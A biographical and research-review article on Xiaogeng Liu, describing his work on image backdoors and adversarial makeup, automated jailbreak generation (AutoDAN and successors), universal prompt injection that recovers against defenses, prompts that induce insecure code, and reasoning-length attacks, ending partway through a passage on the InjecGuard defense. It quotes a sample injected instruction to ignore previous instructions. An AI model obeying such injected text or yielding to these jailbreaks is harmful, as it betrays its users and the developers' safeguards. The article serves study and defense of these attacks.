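# Xiaogeng Liu: education, collaborators and research on the security of language models

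## Who is Xiaogeng Liu, and where and with whom has he worked?

Xiaogeng Liu is a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. His early papers were about image recognition. Since 2023 he has worked mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on software agents built from them. His best-known work is AutoDAN, a 2023 paper on generating jailbreak prompts automatically, which he wrote as first author with Nan Xu, Muhao Chen and his supervisor, Chaowei Xiao. It appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

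### Basic terms

Liu first worked on adversarial examples and backdoors, a part of computer security that is older than chatbots. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice that an image classifier then mislabels. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants before the model is used, usually during training. It appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

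Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what this safety training should make it refuse. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps to finish a task. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop, in which the user sends a request, the model reasons about it and picks a tool, and the tool's response guides the next choice until the agent finishes. The model reads whatever the tools return, and strangers may have written some of it. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Li and colleagues give the example of an Amazon product review that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and buy a red shirt. The person typing a jailbreak is the attacker,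 whereas the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection and may never see the injected text.

Researchers in this field mostly measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal according to a stated test. In their work on agents, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent does what the injected text asked for. In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, which deals with jailbreaks, Liu and Xiao (2025) use a second language model to judge whether each answer is both harmful and relevant to the request. Success rates from these two kinds of test are hardly comparable.

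Many attacks in this literature are black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only a model's outputs. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website has this access, so far more people could try a black-box attack than one that needs a copy of the model.

A guardrail model is a separate model or filter that screens the inputs or actions of a main model. It typically fails by over-defense, which means flagging harmless inputs. For example, a filter that blocked any message containing the word "ignore" would stop the red-shirt review, but it would also block a request to ignore the outliers in a spreadsheet. A low attack success rate therefore means little by itself, since an agent that refuses every task also has a rate of zero. Li and colleagues also report how often the agent finishes its user's task, with and without an attack.

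### From Wuhan to Wisconsin and Johns Hopkins

Liu received a master's degree in cybersecurity in 2023 from Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China, according to his profile on the research site of the chip company NVIDIA, which has given him a fellowship. His entry in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's staff directory lists the same degree without a year. Neither page lists an undergraduate degree.

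After HUST, he went to Wisconsin for a doctorate under Xiao. The profiles don't include the month he started. AutoDAN came out in October 2023 with Xiao as last author, usually the supervisor's position in computer science, so the two were working together by then.

Xiao had not been at Wisconsin long himself. He earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan, then worked at NVIDIA as a research scientist on the robustness of machine-learning systems. He moved from NVIDIA to a post at Arizona State University, according to the university's page *Chaowei Xiao*, which also mentions that the Science Museum in London displays a piece of his research on adversarial machine learning. Xiao writes that he then spent two years at Wisconsin as an assistant professor before joining Johns Hopkins. Throughout his time at Johns Hopkins so far, he has also been a faculty researcher at NVIDIA.

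Xiao's group is the Safe And secure Foundation mOdel systems Lab, or SaFoLab. According to SaFoLab's *About*, it works on trustworthy language-model systems, including models that handle images as well as text, and Xiao's interests range from jailbreaks and prompt injection to self-driving cars. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists him in *Chaowei Xiao* as a 2024 early-career fellow of AI2050, its programme for AI research. SaFoLab's *News* also records support from Amazon and Apple in late 2024.

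Liu moved with Xiao from Wisconsin to Johns Hopkins, probably in summer 2025. SaFoLab's directory, *People*, lists him as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins who transferred from Wisconsin, but gives no date. The first version of *DRIFT*, from June 2025, lists both Liu and Xiao at Wisconsin. *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, from October 2025, lists both at Johns Hopkins and gives a Johns Hopkins email address for Liu, though its code is still in an online repository with Wisconsin's abbreviation in its name. The formal transfer could have happened some weeks before June or after October, because authors sometimes print the institution where they did the work and sometimes the one they have just joined. A summer move also fits Xiao's two years at Wisconsin.

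SaFoLab lists five doctoral students. Liu and Zhengyue Zhao transferred, while Yingzi Ma is still at Wisconsin. The other two, Hao Li and Weidi Luo, are students at other universities whom Xiao co-advises.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's directory conflicts with this, still listing Liu as a current doctoral student with a Wisconsin email address. Most likely, nobody has taken the entry down. It is undated and links to his old GitHub homepage, whereas his account on Hugging Face (*Xiaogeng Liu*), a site where researchers share models and data, links to a newer homepage under his own name. The lab also states explicitly that he transferred, and two later papers list a Johns Hopkins address for him.

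The second of those papers, *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studies prompts that make models reason at excessive length. It places him at Johns Hopkins at the start of 2026, which is the latest dated evidence of where he works. NVIDIA and SaFoLab both describe him as a doctoral student there, but neither gives an expected date for his degree.

### The NVIDIA fellowship

While still at Wisconsin, Liu won an NVIDIA Graduate Fellowship for 2025–2026. NVIDIA gave awards of up to $60,000 each to ten doctoral students and named five more as finalists. The programme has run for more than two decades and accepts applicants worldwide. NVIDIA said applications had again reached a record but did not publish the number. Most of the other winners work on efficient computing, robots, vision or generative tools. Liu's project is the only one of the ten that is wholly about security and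 robustness, although Ruisi Cai of the University of Texas at Austin combines work on efficient training with AI security and privacy.

SaFoLab dates Liu's NVIDIA fellowship to 2024, NVIDIA's list of winners is headed 2025, and the funding is for the academic year 2025–2026, but all three refer to the same award. SaFoLab uses the date he won and lists the news under October 2024. That month may be approximate, because the same list puts acceptances from five conferences with quite different calendars under January 2025. *CS PhD student Yunze Man receives NVIDIA fellowship* (Adams, 2025), a February 2025 report on another winner at the University of Illinois, confirms the 2025–2026 award period. NVIDIA's list of winners places Liu at Wisconsin and its profile of him places him at Johns Hopkins because he moved in between.

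Fellows intern at NVIDIA in the summer before the fellowship year, which for Liu would have been 2025, but it is not clear whether he did. *ReasoningBomb* has three co-authors from NVIDIA besides Xiao (Sanjay Kariyappa, Chong Xiang and G. Edward Suh). An internship could explain their involvement, but Xiao's own job there could explain it equally well, and Suh had already worked with Liu on AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN that ICLR accepted before that summer. *ReasoningBomb* lists no NVIDIA affiliation for Liu.

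According to the NVIDIA profile that accompanied the award, he wants to build defenses that keep a model reliable under attack and under unexpected changes to its input, without reducing its performance on ordinary work. He sees such methods as a basis for cybersecurity tools, autonomous systems and systems that make decisions in changing conditions.

This is the language of defense, but *AutoDAN*, *AutoDAN-Turbo*, *AutoDAN-Reasoning* and *ReasoningBomb*, all papers he has led, present attacks. The company's announcement describes his work more closely when it mentions "evaluating and enhancing" models, with evaluation first. Liu and Xiao offer the standard justification that developers need automated attacks to find and fix weaknesses. Many people in computer security would accept that, though it leaves the fixing to others unless the same researchers also build defenses. Liu has worked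 on some defenses too, more often as a co-author than as the lead.

### Collaborators

Six papers from Liu's doctoral years give a rough idea of whom he works with: *AutoDAN*, *AutoDAN-Turbo*, *DRIFT*, *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, *ReasoningBomb*, and one led by Zhengyue Zhao. Xiao is the last author on all six. This slightly overstates Xiao's share of Liu's work, because three of the author lists come from Xiao's own list of publications, which includes only papers he worked on. None of Liu's other coauthors is on more than two of the six, and *AutoDAN-Reasoning* is by Liu and Xiao alone.

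Muhao Chen, of the University of California, Davis, has worked with Liu longer than any other outside collaborator. He co-authored AutoDAN in 2023, early in Liu's doctoral work, and *ReasoningBomb* in 2026, after the move to Johns Hopkins. Nan Xu, who was at the University of Southern California at the time of AutoDAN, has co-authored fewer papers with Liu, including AutoDAN and MuirBench, a test of how well models understand several images at once.

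A second group of Liu's collaborators is connected to Ning Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Zhang and Xiao jointly supervise Hao Li, the first author of *DRIFT*, on which Liu is second author. Zhang's group also contributed to a study of jailbreak prompts, with Zhiyuan Yu as first author and Liu as one of several co-authors. NVIDIA credits Liu with a Distinguished Paper Award for this study at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference on computer security. The award is the most prominent prize on his record. Weidi Luo, the University of Georgia student in Xiao's lab, has worked with Liu on JailBreakV-28K, a set of jailbreak tests for models that accept images, and on a study of how models can infer where a photograph was taken.

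Somesh Jha, Patrick McDaniel and Bo Li also coauthored both AutoDAN-Turbo and the paper that Zhao led. These papers have six and ten authors, most of them senior, so this is weaker evidence of a close working relationship with Liu than two papers with Chen or Hao Li would be.

Few of these collaborations began before Liu was at Wisconsin. One that did is with Yechao Zhang, who was Liu's co-author at HUST and later the third author of *ReasoningBomb*, by then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The second author, Xinyan Wang, was at Wisconsin, so Liu was still publishing with people there after he had left.

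## What did he study before language models?

From 2021 to 2023, at HUST, Liu worked on the security of image recognition systems and co-wrote five papers. He is first author of one, on a backdoor detector called TeCo, and second author of another, on a privacy tool called AMT-GAN. On the other three he is third, fifth and sixth author. Shengshan Hu and Minghui Li are co-authors on all five, so the choice of topics was probably theirs at least as much as his.

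The earliest paper, *AdvHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), describes an attack on image search. Liu is the third of its six authors. Some search systems turn each picture into a short binary code and return the pictures whose codes are closest. *AdvHash* presents a single patch that attacks these systems. When the patch is pasted onto any picture from a chosen category, the system returns pictures from a different category of the attacker's choice.

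### Makeup that misleads face recognition

Face-recognition systems can identify people's social media profiles and track their relationships from the photographs they post. In *Protecting Facial Privacy*, which appeared at the 2022 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used adversarial examples to protect people from this. Their method, AMT-GAN, was meant to let people alter a photograph before posting it, so that a face-recognition system would match it to someone else.

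Earlier methods struggled to do this without spoiling the picture. A person posting a photograph doesn't know which recognition model will process it, so the changes have to work on models their designer has never seen. Researchers call this property transferability. Many methods searched for the best changes to one photograph at a time, using an available model, and tended to exploit quirks that other models did not share. Stronger changes transferred better but were visible as noise on the face. Other methods confined the changes to a patch, which looked odd. One of these, Adv-Makeup, altered only the area around the eyes and left sharp edges there.

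Hu and colleagues allowed the changes to be large but made them look like makeup, which people expect to see on a face. AMT-GAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes the user's photograph and a reference photograph of someone wearing makeup, and transfers the makeup to the user's face. Training also rewards the generator when several face-recognition models match the result to a chosen target person. Random resizing and noise during training discourage changes that fool only one model.

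These two aims conflicted. Makeup-transfer networks usually learn by adding makeup to a photograph and then removing it, with a penalty for any difference from the original. The adversarial changes disrupted the removal step because the generator could no longer process its own output correctly. The researchers added a module that strips out the adversarial changes before this step without changing how the face looks.

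They first tested AMT-GAN on four face-recognition models and two sets of photographs, each time training against three models and attacking the fourth. It had the highest success rate in four of the eight combinations of model and photograph set. Its rates ranged from 17% to 90%, and on Facenet an earlier method, TIP-IM, had about twice its success rate.

Commercial services are a more realistic test because outsiders can't inspect their models. On Face++, the average confidence that a photograph altered by AMT-GAN showed the target person was 64.58 out of 100, against 61.99 for the best competing method. On Aliyun it was 53.53 against 32.37. The paper also names Microsoft's service as a target but reports no average for it. Someone worried about privacy mostly wants to know whether a service still recognises them, and these scores don't measure that, because a photograph could resemble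 both the user and the target.

The authors acknowledge that AMT-GAN worked better and produced better-looking results on photographs of women, which they attribute to an imbalance in the makeup photographs used for training. This is a serious limit for a privacy tool, since many people who might want one would not post a picture of themselves in makeup.

Liu was also sixth of eight authors on a study of why adversarial examples transfer between models. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain this transfer by a trade-off between two properties of the model the attacker practises on: how smoothly its errors vary as the input changes, and how closely the directions in which it is vulnerable match the target's. They used this explanation to train better practice models, and tested the resulting attacks on three commercial platforms.

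### TeCo

The TeCo paper, *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), appeared at CVPR and is Liu's earliest with Xiao. It lists Liu at HUST and Xiao, the last of its eight authors, at Arizona State, so the two were working together before Liu started his doctorate at Wisconsin.

A defender who can't repair a backdoored model can still try to catch images with the trigger as they arrive. Earlier detectors needed resources such as access to the model's internals, its confidence scores, a stock of clean images or a guess about what the trigger looks like. Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender has none of these and sees only the label the model gives each image. A company that rents an image classifier through a cloud service could be in this position.

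Their method builds on a test in which they damaged images in different ways. A backdoored model's accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate for most kinds of damage, but when the images contained a trigger, some kinds soon disabled the backdoor while others barely affected it. The authors suspect that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut that withstands some kinds of damage much better than others.

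To check an image, TeCo first records the label the model gives it. It then applies 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, which measures their spread. TeCo flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

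Suppose, using invented numbers and only four corruptions, that one photograph's label changes at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the corruptions all had much the same effect. A second photograph gives 1, 6, 6 and 2, where 6 means that the label survived the corruption at full strength. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.28, which suggests a trigger. For defenders with no data of their own, the authors propose a threshold of 1, which would pass the first photograph and flag the second.

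TeCo would pass an image as clean if its trigger survived every corruption, because all fifteen values would be 6 and their standard deviation would be zero.

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on 68 backdoored models, covering five image datasets, four model architectures and seven backdoor attacks. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. TeCo averaged 0.943, about 10% higher than FreqDetector, which was the better of two earlier detectors and needs clean images for training.

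TeCo's advantage came mostly from consistency. FreqDetector was nearly perfect against some attacks, but it scored between 0.43 and 0.66 against WaNet, an attack that warps the image very slightly. TeCo scored at least 0.88 against WaNet. Its worst result was 0.68 against BadNets, the oldest of the seven attacks, on one architecture where FreqDetector scored 0.99.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. With the threshold fixed at 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly in tests where roughly half the images had triggers. Nearly all the images sent to a real service would be clean, so if TeCo flagged even a tenth of them, false alarms would far outnumber real detections.

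The authors also tried to defeat their own method. They retrained three of the backdoors with an added penalty that pushed the model to react to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. For BadNets, the heaviest penalty cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.58, but it also cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 51%, which a user would notice.

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade TeCo to some degree but weaken their attack by doing so. Their results are less reassuring for SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image. The lightest penalty lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59, while the backdoor's success rate fell only from 97% to 92% and accuracy on clean images from 93% to 90%. The same method failed on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC was about 0.91. But an attacker who controls the training can check whether the evasion has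 worked before releasing the model.

### How TeCo fared in later tests

Liu and colleagues described TeCo as the first detector of its kind to need only labels, with no extra data or assumptions. That claim is questionable because *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) had presented another label-only detector about a month earlier. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by increasing factors and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. The two groups probably worked in parallel.

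Other researchers have since compared their own detectors with TeCo. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran TeCo's official code with default settings and reported average AUROCs of 0.858, 0.907 and 0.908 on three datasets. These are somewhat below the original average, though still good. The results differ most for an attack called Blended, which overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured 0.675 against it, while Liu and colleagues had found about 0.93. The two teams used slightly different models, which may or may not explain so large a gap. Hou and colleagues' detector averaged at least 0.969 on each dataset, but it needs full access to the model and 100 clean images.

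TeCo did much worse in the newest test. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in vision transformers, the type of network that now processes images in most systems combining pictures and text. TeCo scored 0.63, 0.51 and 0.89 against three attacks, and the second score is little better than guessing. Even in the best case, it caught 99% of triggered images but also flagged 40% of clean ones. The attacks are a more likely cause of the low scores than the architecture, because TeCo had averaged 0.985 on one vision transformer in the original tests. All three attacks use triggers optimised by the attacker, and two were designed specifically for vision transformers.

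TeCo was also slow. It may have to query the model 75 times about a single image, and in these tests it took between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds per image, against less than 0.02 seconds for Huang and colleagues' detector. Liu and colleagues had already listed the amount of computation as a limitation. Both later teams were promoting rival methods and had some reason to want TeCo to do badly, but its slowness and weakness against newer attacks are real problems for anyone who might use it. Unlike both rivals, TeCo still has the advantage of not needing access to the model's internals.

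Huang and colleagues could not run TeCo on their fourth attack because the target, LLaVA, describes images in sentences, and TeCo needs a label that either changes or doesn't. For the same reason, no one could apply TeCo directly to a chatbot.

*PointCRT* (Hu et al., 2023) adapted TeCo's corruption test to point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points in space. Xiaogeng Liu is fifth of the eight authors. The team found that detectors made for flat images failed on this data. *PointCRT* therefore feeds the whole list of severities to a classifier, whereas TeCo reduces the list to a single standard deviation. *PointCRT*'s average AUROC was above 0.934.

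### Links to the language-model work

Some of the concerns in these papers recur in Liu's work on language models, though this is an interpretation of the papers. Liu's own descriptions of his interests are too general to confirm it, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's directory lists only trustworthy AI and responsible machine-learning systems.

The clearest link between this work and his research on language models is an interest in attacks that look natural. AMT-GAN makes large changes to a face that look like ordinary makeup, and AutoDAN searches for jailbreak prompts that read like ordinary writing. Black-box access also recurs. AMT-GAN's users don't know which model will examine their photographs, TeCo's defenders see only labels, and people attacking a commercial chatbot usually see only its answers.

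Automatic search is a weaker link between his image research and his later work on language models. AdvHash and AMT-GAN both use optimisation to find the right changes to an image, as AutoDAN does with prompts, but so does most research on adversarial examples. The image techniques also don't transfer easily to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

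These interests also may not have started with Liu. Hu was the first author of AMT-GAN, which cites a 2018 paper by Xiao on using generative adversarial networks to produce adversarial examples.

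## What did his research on jailbreaks and prompt injection find?

In seven papers from October 2023 to early 2026, Liu and his co-authors showed that attackers can automate the search for prompts that make language models misbehave, and that defenses that stop hand-written or clumsy attacks often fail against automated ones. Liu is first or joint first author of five of the papers. Attack success rates range from nearly 100% to below 1% depending on the model, so a single figure can mislead.

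### AutoDAN

In early 2023, hobbyists wrote most jailbreaks. The best known were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which ask a chatbot to play an assistant without rules. These prompts took effort to write and tended to stop working when developers updated their models. That summer, another group published GCG, an attack that automated the process but produced gibberish. A simple filter can catch gibberish by measuring its perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the text.

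In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could produce jailbreaks that read like ordinary writing. Their program starts from a hand-written jailbreak and repeatedly rewords and recombines it, keeping the versions that come closest to working. They tested it with 520 harmful requests on three openly available models, Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2.

AutoDAN and GCG both succeeded at least 97% of the time on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Llama 2, AutoDAN succeeded 61% of the time, GCG 45% and the hand-written prompt 2%. A perplexity filter, which screens out gibberish, cut GCG's success rate to about 40% on Vicuna and Guanaco and to zero on Llama 2, but it did not change AutoDAN's rates. Defenders therefore could not rely on such a filter as their main protection.

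These rates count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Liu and colleagues knew this was crude, so they also had GPT-4 judge whether each answer responded to the request. By that test AutoDAN did slightly better on Llama 2, at 66%, but worse than GCG on Guanaco. They also compared several judges on the same 50 answers. People counted 14% of the answers as successful attacks, GPT-4 24% and GPT-3.5 74%. The GPT-3.5 figure is high partly because they counted an attack as successful whenever the judge's own content filter was triggered. Even so, the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack.

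AutoDAN's search needs a copy of the target model, so the team attacked commercial models with prompts it had made for Llama 2. These worked 66% of the time on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but less than 1% of the time on GPT-4. The team left the newest commercial models to future work.

AutoDAN later looked weaker on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks. Its success rate averaged 52.8% across 21 models, close behind GCG's 54.3%, but was only 0.5% on the same small Llama 2 model where it had first scored 61%. The original test left out Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when a strong system prompt is present. AutoDAN scored 75% on Zephyr, a model that complied with 66% of the requests when asked directly,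 so models with little protection raised its average considerably.

By October 2025, Liu had stopped using the original AutoDAN for comparison and measured his newest jailbreak method only against its successor, AutoDAN-Turbo. Nearly all the models in the HarmBench comparison date from 2023, so AutoDAN's rates there are weak evidence of how it would perform against chatbots on sale in 2026.

A different attack, also named *AutoDAN*, appeared in the same month. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also wanted readable jailbreaks that pass perplexity filters, but their method writes them from scratch instead of starting from a human's prompt. They also used it to make models reveal their system prompts. The two teams share no authors, and a mention of "AutoDAN" without a citation could refer to either attack.

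### Jailbreaks written by people

Liu's AutoDAN depends on prompts that people have already written. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how people write these prompts. The study won the USENIX award, and Liu was the second of its six authors.

The team collected 448 jailbreak prompts, mostly from forums and similar websites, and wrote 161 harmful questions. They tested combinations of the two on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and six annotators graded the answers. Anything short of an outright refusal counted as a success, and 20% to 29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of prompt. The most successful types asked the model to imitate a different AI system or mixed several approaches. GPT-4 was the hardest to jailbreak, but four of the prompts worked more than half the time on average across all three models.

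The researchers then asked 92 people to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5. The 46 novices had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking as low, and the 46 experts had rated theirs as high. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone had used ChatGPT before and could try as often as they liked. Of the novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, which never worked. Many later succeeded, and some invented an approach that was not in the researchers' collection, but others never succeeded. The experts succeeded more often and got more detailed answers.

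Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can write jailbreaks well enough without it, though a study with 46 people in each group could easily miss a modest effect.

They conclude that users often succeed regardless of expertise. That seems fair for this task, but the task was easy. In their own tests of the collected prompts, requests for misinformation got through most often, 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% for explicit content. Novices might do much worse with requests that developers guard against more closely.

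The team also built a prototype in which one language model rewrites failed prompts and another grades the results. It turned 729 of the participants' 766 failed attempts into successful ones, so a developer who sees a prompt fail can't assume that a reworded version will fail too.

### Prompt injection and insecure code

Someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't know what the user will ask about that page, whereas someone writing a jailbreak knows what the harmful request will be. Liu, the first author, worked with Yu and colleagues on *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), which examines whether a single piece of injected text can work regardless of the user's request.

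Their method uses the model's internal calculations to search for attack text that works across different tasks. They trained it on only five examples, then tested the resulting text on 1,400 others covering seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. They attacked only Llama 2. The attack replaced the model's answer with a fixed message 81% of the time. It succeeded about 35% of the time when the answer also had to be relevant to the user's request, which would make the attack harder to notice.

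The three hand-written injections they tried for comparison scored zero in every test. Earlier researchers had found such injections effective, but often with harmless goals, such as switching the model from one language task to another. The automated attack's success rate with a fixed message varied by task. It was 96% on hate-speech detection but 36% on summarization, which is probably closer to what people ask of an assistant.

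Liu and colleagues then tried five existing defenses, such as rephrasing the outside text or warning the model to ignore any instructions in it. These reduced the success of the fixed-message attack by about a third, but when the researchers repeated the search with the defenses in place, the attack recovered to 85% of its original performance. They argue that anyone testing a defense should use optimized attacks, because hand-written ones make it look safer than it is. This is a strong argument because real attackers can also adapt, although this kind of search is much harder without a copy of the model.

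The attack builds on GCG, and the researchers acknowledge that perplexity filters work against it, a weakness that AutoDAN avoids. They object that these filters take a lot of computation because they require running a language model an additional time. That objection isn't very convincing, as the AutoDAN team had measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

In *DeceptPrompt*, Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023) investigated whether adding a few harmless-looking sentences to a programming request could lead a model to write code that works but contains a security flaw. Fangzhou Wu was first author and Liu second. They searched for such sentences with an evolutionary method much like AutoDAN's.

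They tested Code Llama, StarChat and two sizes of WizardCoder on 40 programming tasks. With the added text, the models produced the intended flaw in 40% to 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 0% to 22.5% without it. The abstract gives the average improvement as 50%, but that is roughly the average success rate with the added text. The average rise was a little under 40 percentage points. Code Llama's starting rate was zero partly because they chose tasks on which it had written safe code. Still, rewording the same request could lead a model to write unsafe code instead of safe code, so developers need to check the code itself even when the prompt looks harmless.

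### AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoDAN-Reasoning

The original AutoDAN needed a copy of the target model and a human-written prompt to start from. Liu, his joint first author Peiran Li and colleagues (2024) designed *AutoDAN-Turbo* to work without either. It uses language models to attack a target, grade its answers and build a library of tactics that worked.

AutoDAN-Turbo averaged a 57.7% success rate on HarmBench across eight models, against 33.1% for the best of five earlier black-box attacks. It reached 88.5% on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, whereas the original AutoDAN had barely worked on an earlier GPT-4. The library of tactics it learned by attacking a small Llama 2 model also worked on larger and newer models, and success rates fell by less than 4% on harmful requests from other collections. This is probably the most useful finding for defenders, because it suggests that models share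 weaknesses that blocking individual prompts won't remove.

However, the answers were often of limited use to an attacker. Liu and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which rates the quality of harmful answers from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.25. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded only 3.0% of the time on Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1, both from 2023, while asking directly worked 2.0% of the time on each. So some developers' models could already resist this kind of attack, although HarmBench doesn't measure how often those models also refused harmless requests.

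In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, Liu and Xiao let the system try many prompts at each step instead of one. The success rate rose from 68.9% to 84.5% on the larger of two Llama 3.1 models and from 21.2% to 33.7% on OpenAI's o4-mini. A search that combined several tactics got the best results, which Liu and Xiao attribute to the combinations. But it also sent the target far more prompts than the simpler alternative, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. Either way, tests that allow only one attempt at each step will underestimate an attacker with more time and money.

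### ReasoningBomb

*ReasoningBomb*, from early 2026, is about computing costs, not refusals. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the provider pays to generate that text even when the user has a flat subscription. Liu and colleagues asked whether short, natural-looking prompts could make models reason for far longer than usual, which would waste the provider's money and slow the service for other users. They trained a language model to write such prompts.

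They tested the attack on ten models, including the commercial models Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt, 38% more than with the next best method. Average total output ranged from 2,689 tokens on Kimi-K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2.

Hard questions also lead to long outputs. Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition produced an average of 11,926 tokens of total output, compared with 18,759 for the attack. Defenses are difficult to design because a provider can't easily tell a malicious puzzle from a legitimate hard question. In a test on one model, filters that checked both the prompt and the beginning of the output caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

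To estimate the damage, Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time. When 10% of requests were malicious and responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests used 64.3% of the computing time and halved the number of ordinary requests completed per minute. These figures imply that each malicious request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one.

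That ratio is probably too high for a real service. The ordinary requests were all short factual questions, but many people use reasoning models for harder problems, and commercial servers usually process many requests at once. A limit of about 4,000 tokens reduced the attackers' share of computing time to 27.4%, but would cut off long answers that users need. Liu and his coauthors call for defenses that limit the worst-case cost of a request, which seems more promising than trying to recognize every malicious prompt.

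### Publishing attacks

Liu and his co-authors have released code for AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, AutoDAN-Reasoning and the prompt-injection attack. One objection is that this helps abusers, because people who could not have designed such an attack can download one and may be able to use it before developers have found a fix.

In AutoDAN's ethics statement, Liu and colleagues make the usual argument that studying attacks leads to better defenses. They add that anyone can already get harmful answers from the versions of these open models that have had no safety training, and that new hand-written jailbreaks appear on social media every day. The last two points were good reasons to expect little additional harm from AutoDAN in 2023. The work has also had some benefit, because HarmBench includes AutoDAN among its attacks, which makes it easier for other researchers to test their models against it.

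The case for releasing AutoDAN-Turbo is weaker because it works on commercial models, which usually have no public version without safety training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse it but call it "fundamentally beneficial". They also released a ready-made library of tactics, which spares both researchers and abusers the most expensive part of the process. Sharing the library only with researchers who asked for it would have kept much of the benefit with less risk.

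Authors can also reduce the risk by warning developers. Yu and colleagues write that they disclosed their jailbreak prompts to the developers and worked with them on the problem. The ethics statements for AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo and *ReasoningBomb* don't mention any such contact, though it may have happened. For *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues promise to release the code and data under a licence that permits only academic and defensive use. The licence may restrain companies, but it is unlikely to deter someone willing to sabotage an online service.

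## What defenses and safety tests has he helped to build?

Since 2024, Liu has helped build at least five defenses for language models and agents, and three large test sets to evaluate such models. He shared first authorship of two of the defenses, InjecGuard and AdaShield, and was second or third author of the others. Each defense stopped most attacks in its designers' own tests. Many of those tests used attacks prepared in advance, so it is less clear how well the defenses would work against attackers who adapt to them.

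### InjecGuard

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied over-defense, the flagging of harmless text, in lightweight guardrail models that screen for prompt injections. They found that these models often flag text because of single words that are common in attacks. ProtectAIv2, one of the best open guardrail models at the time, flagged a harmless question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning.

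Hao Li and Liu contributed equally, and the first version lists only them as authors. The final version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It gives the filter a new name and lists Ning Zhang and Xiao as additional authors.

Li and Liu built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences, to measure over-defense. They compared how often words occur in known injections and in ordinary requests, and picked out those that were much more common in the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining trigger words, and the researchers checked them. The test set has equal numbers of sentences with one, two and three trigger words.

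Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so any flag is a mistake. ProtectAIv2 got 56.6% of the sentences right and Meta's PromptGuard less than 1%. But a filter that never flagged anything would score 100%, so the researchers also measured how many real attacks each one caught. LlamaGuard 3, a larger model from Meta, scored 99.7% on NotInject but caught only 28.3% of the attacks.

Li and Liu trained their own filter on about 77,000 examples, mostly from public collections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, added these to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch.

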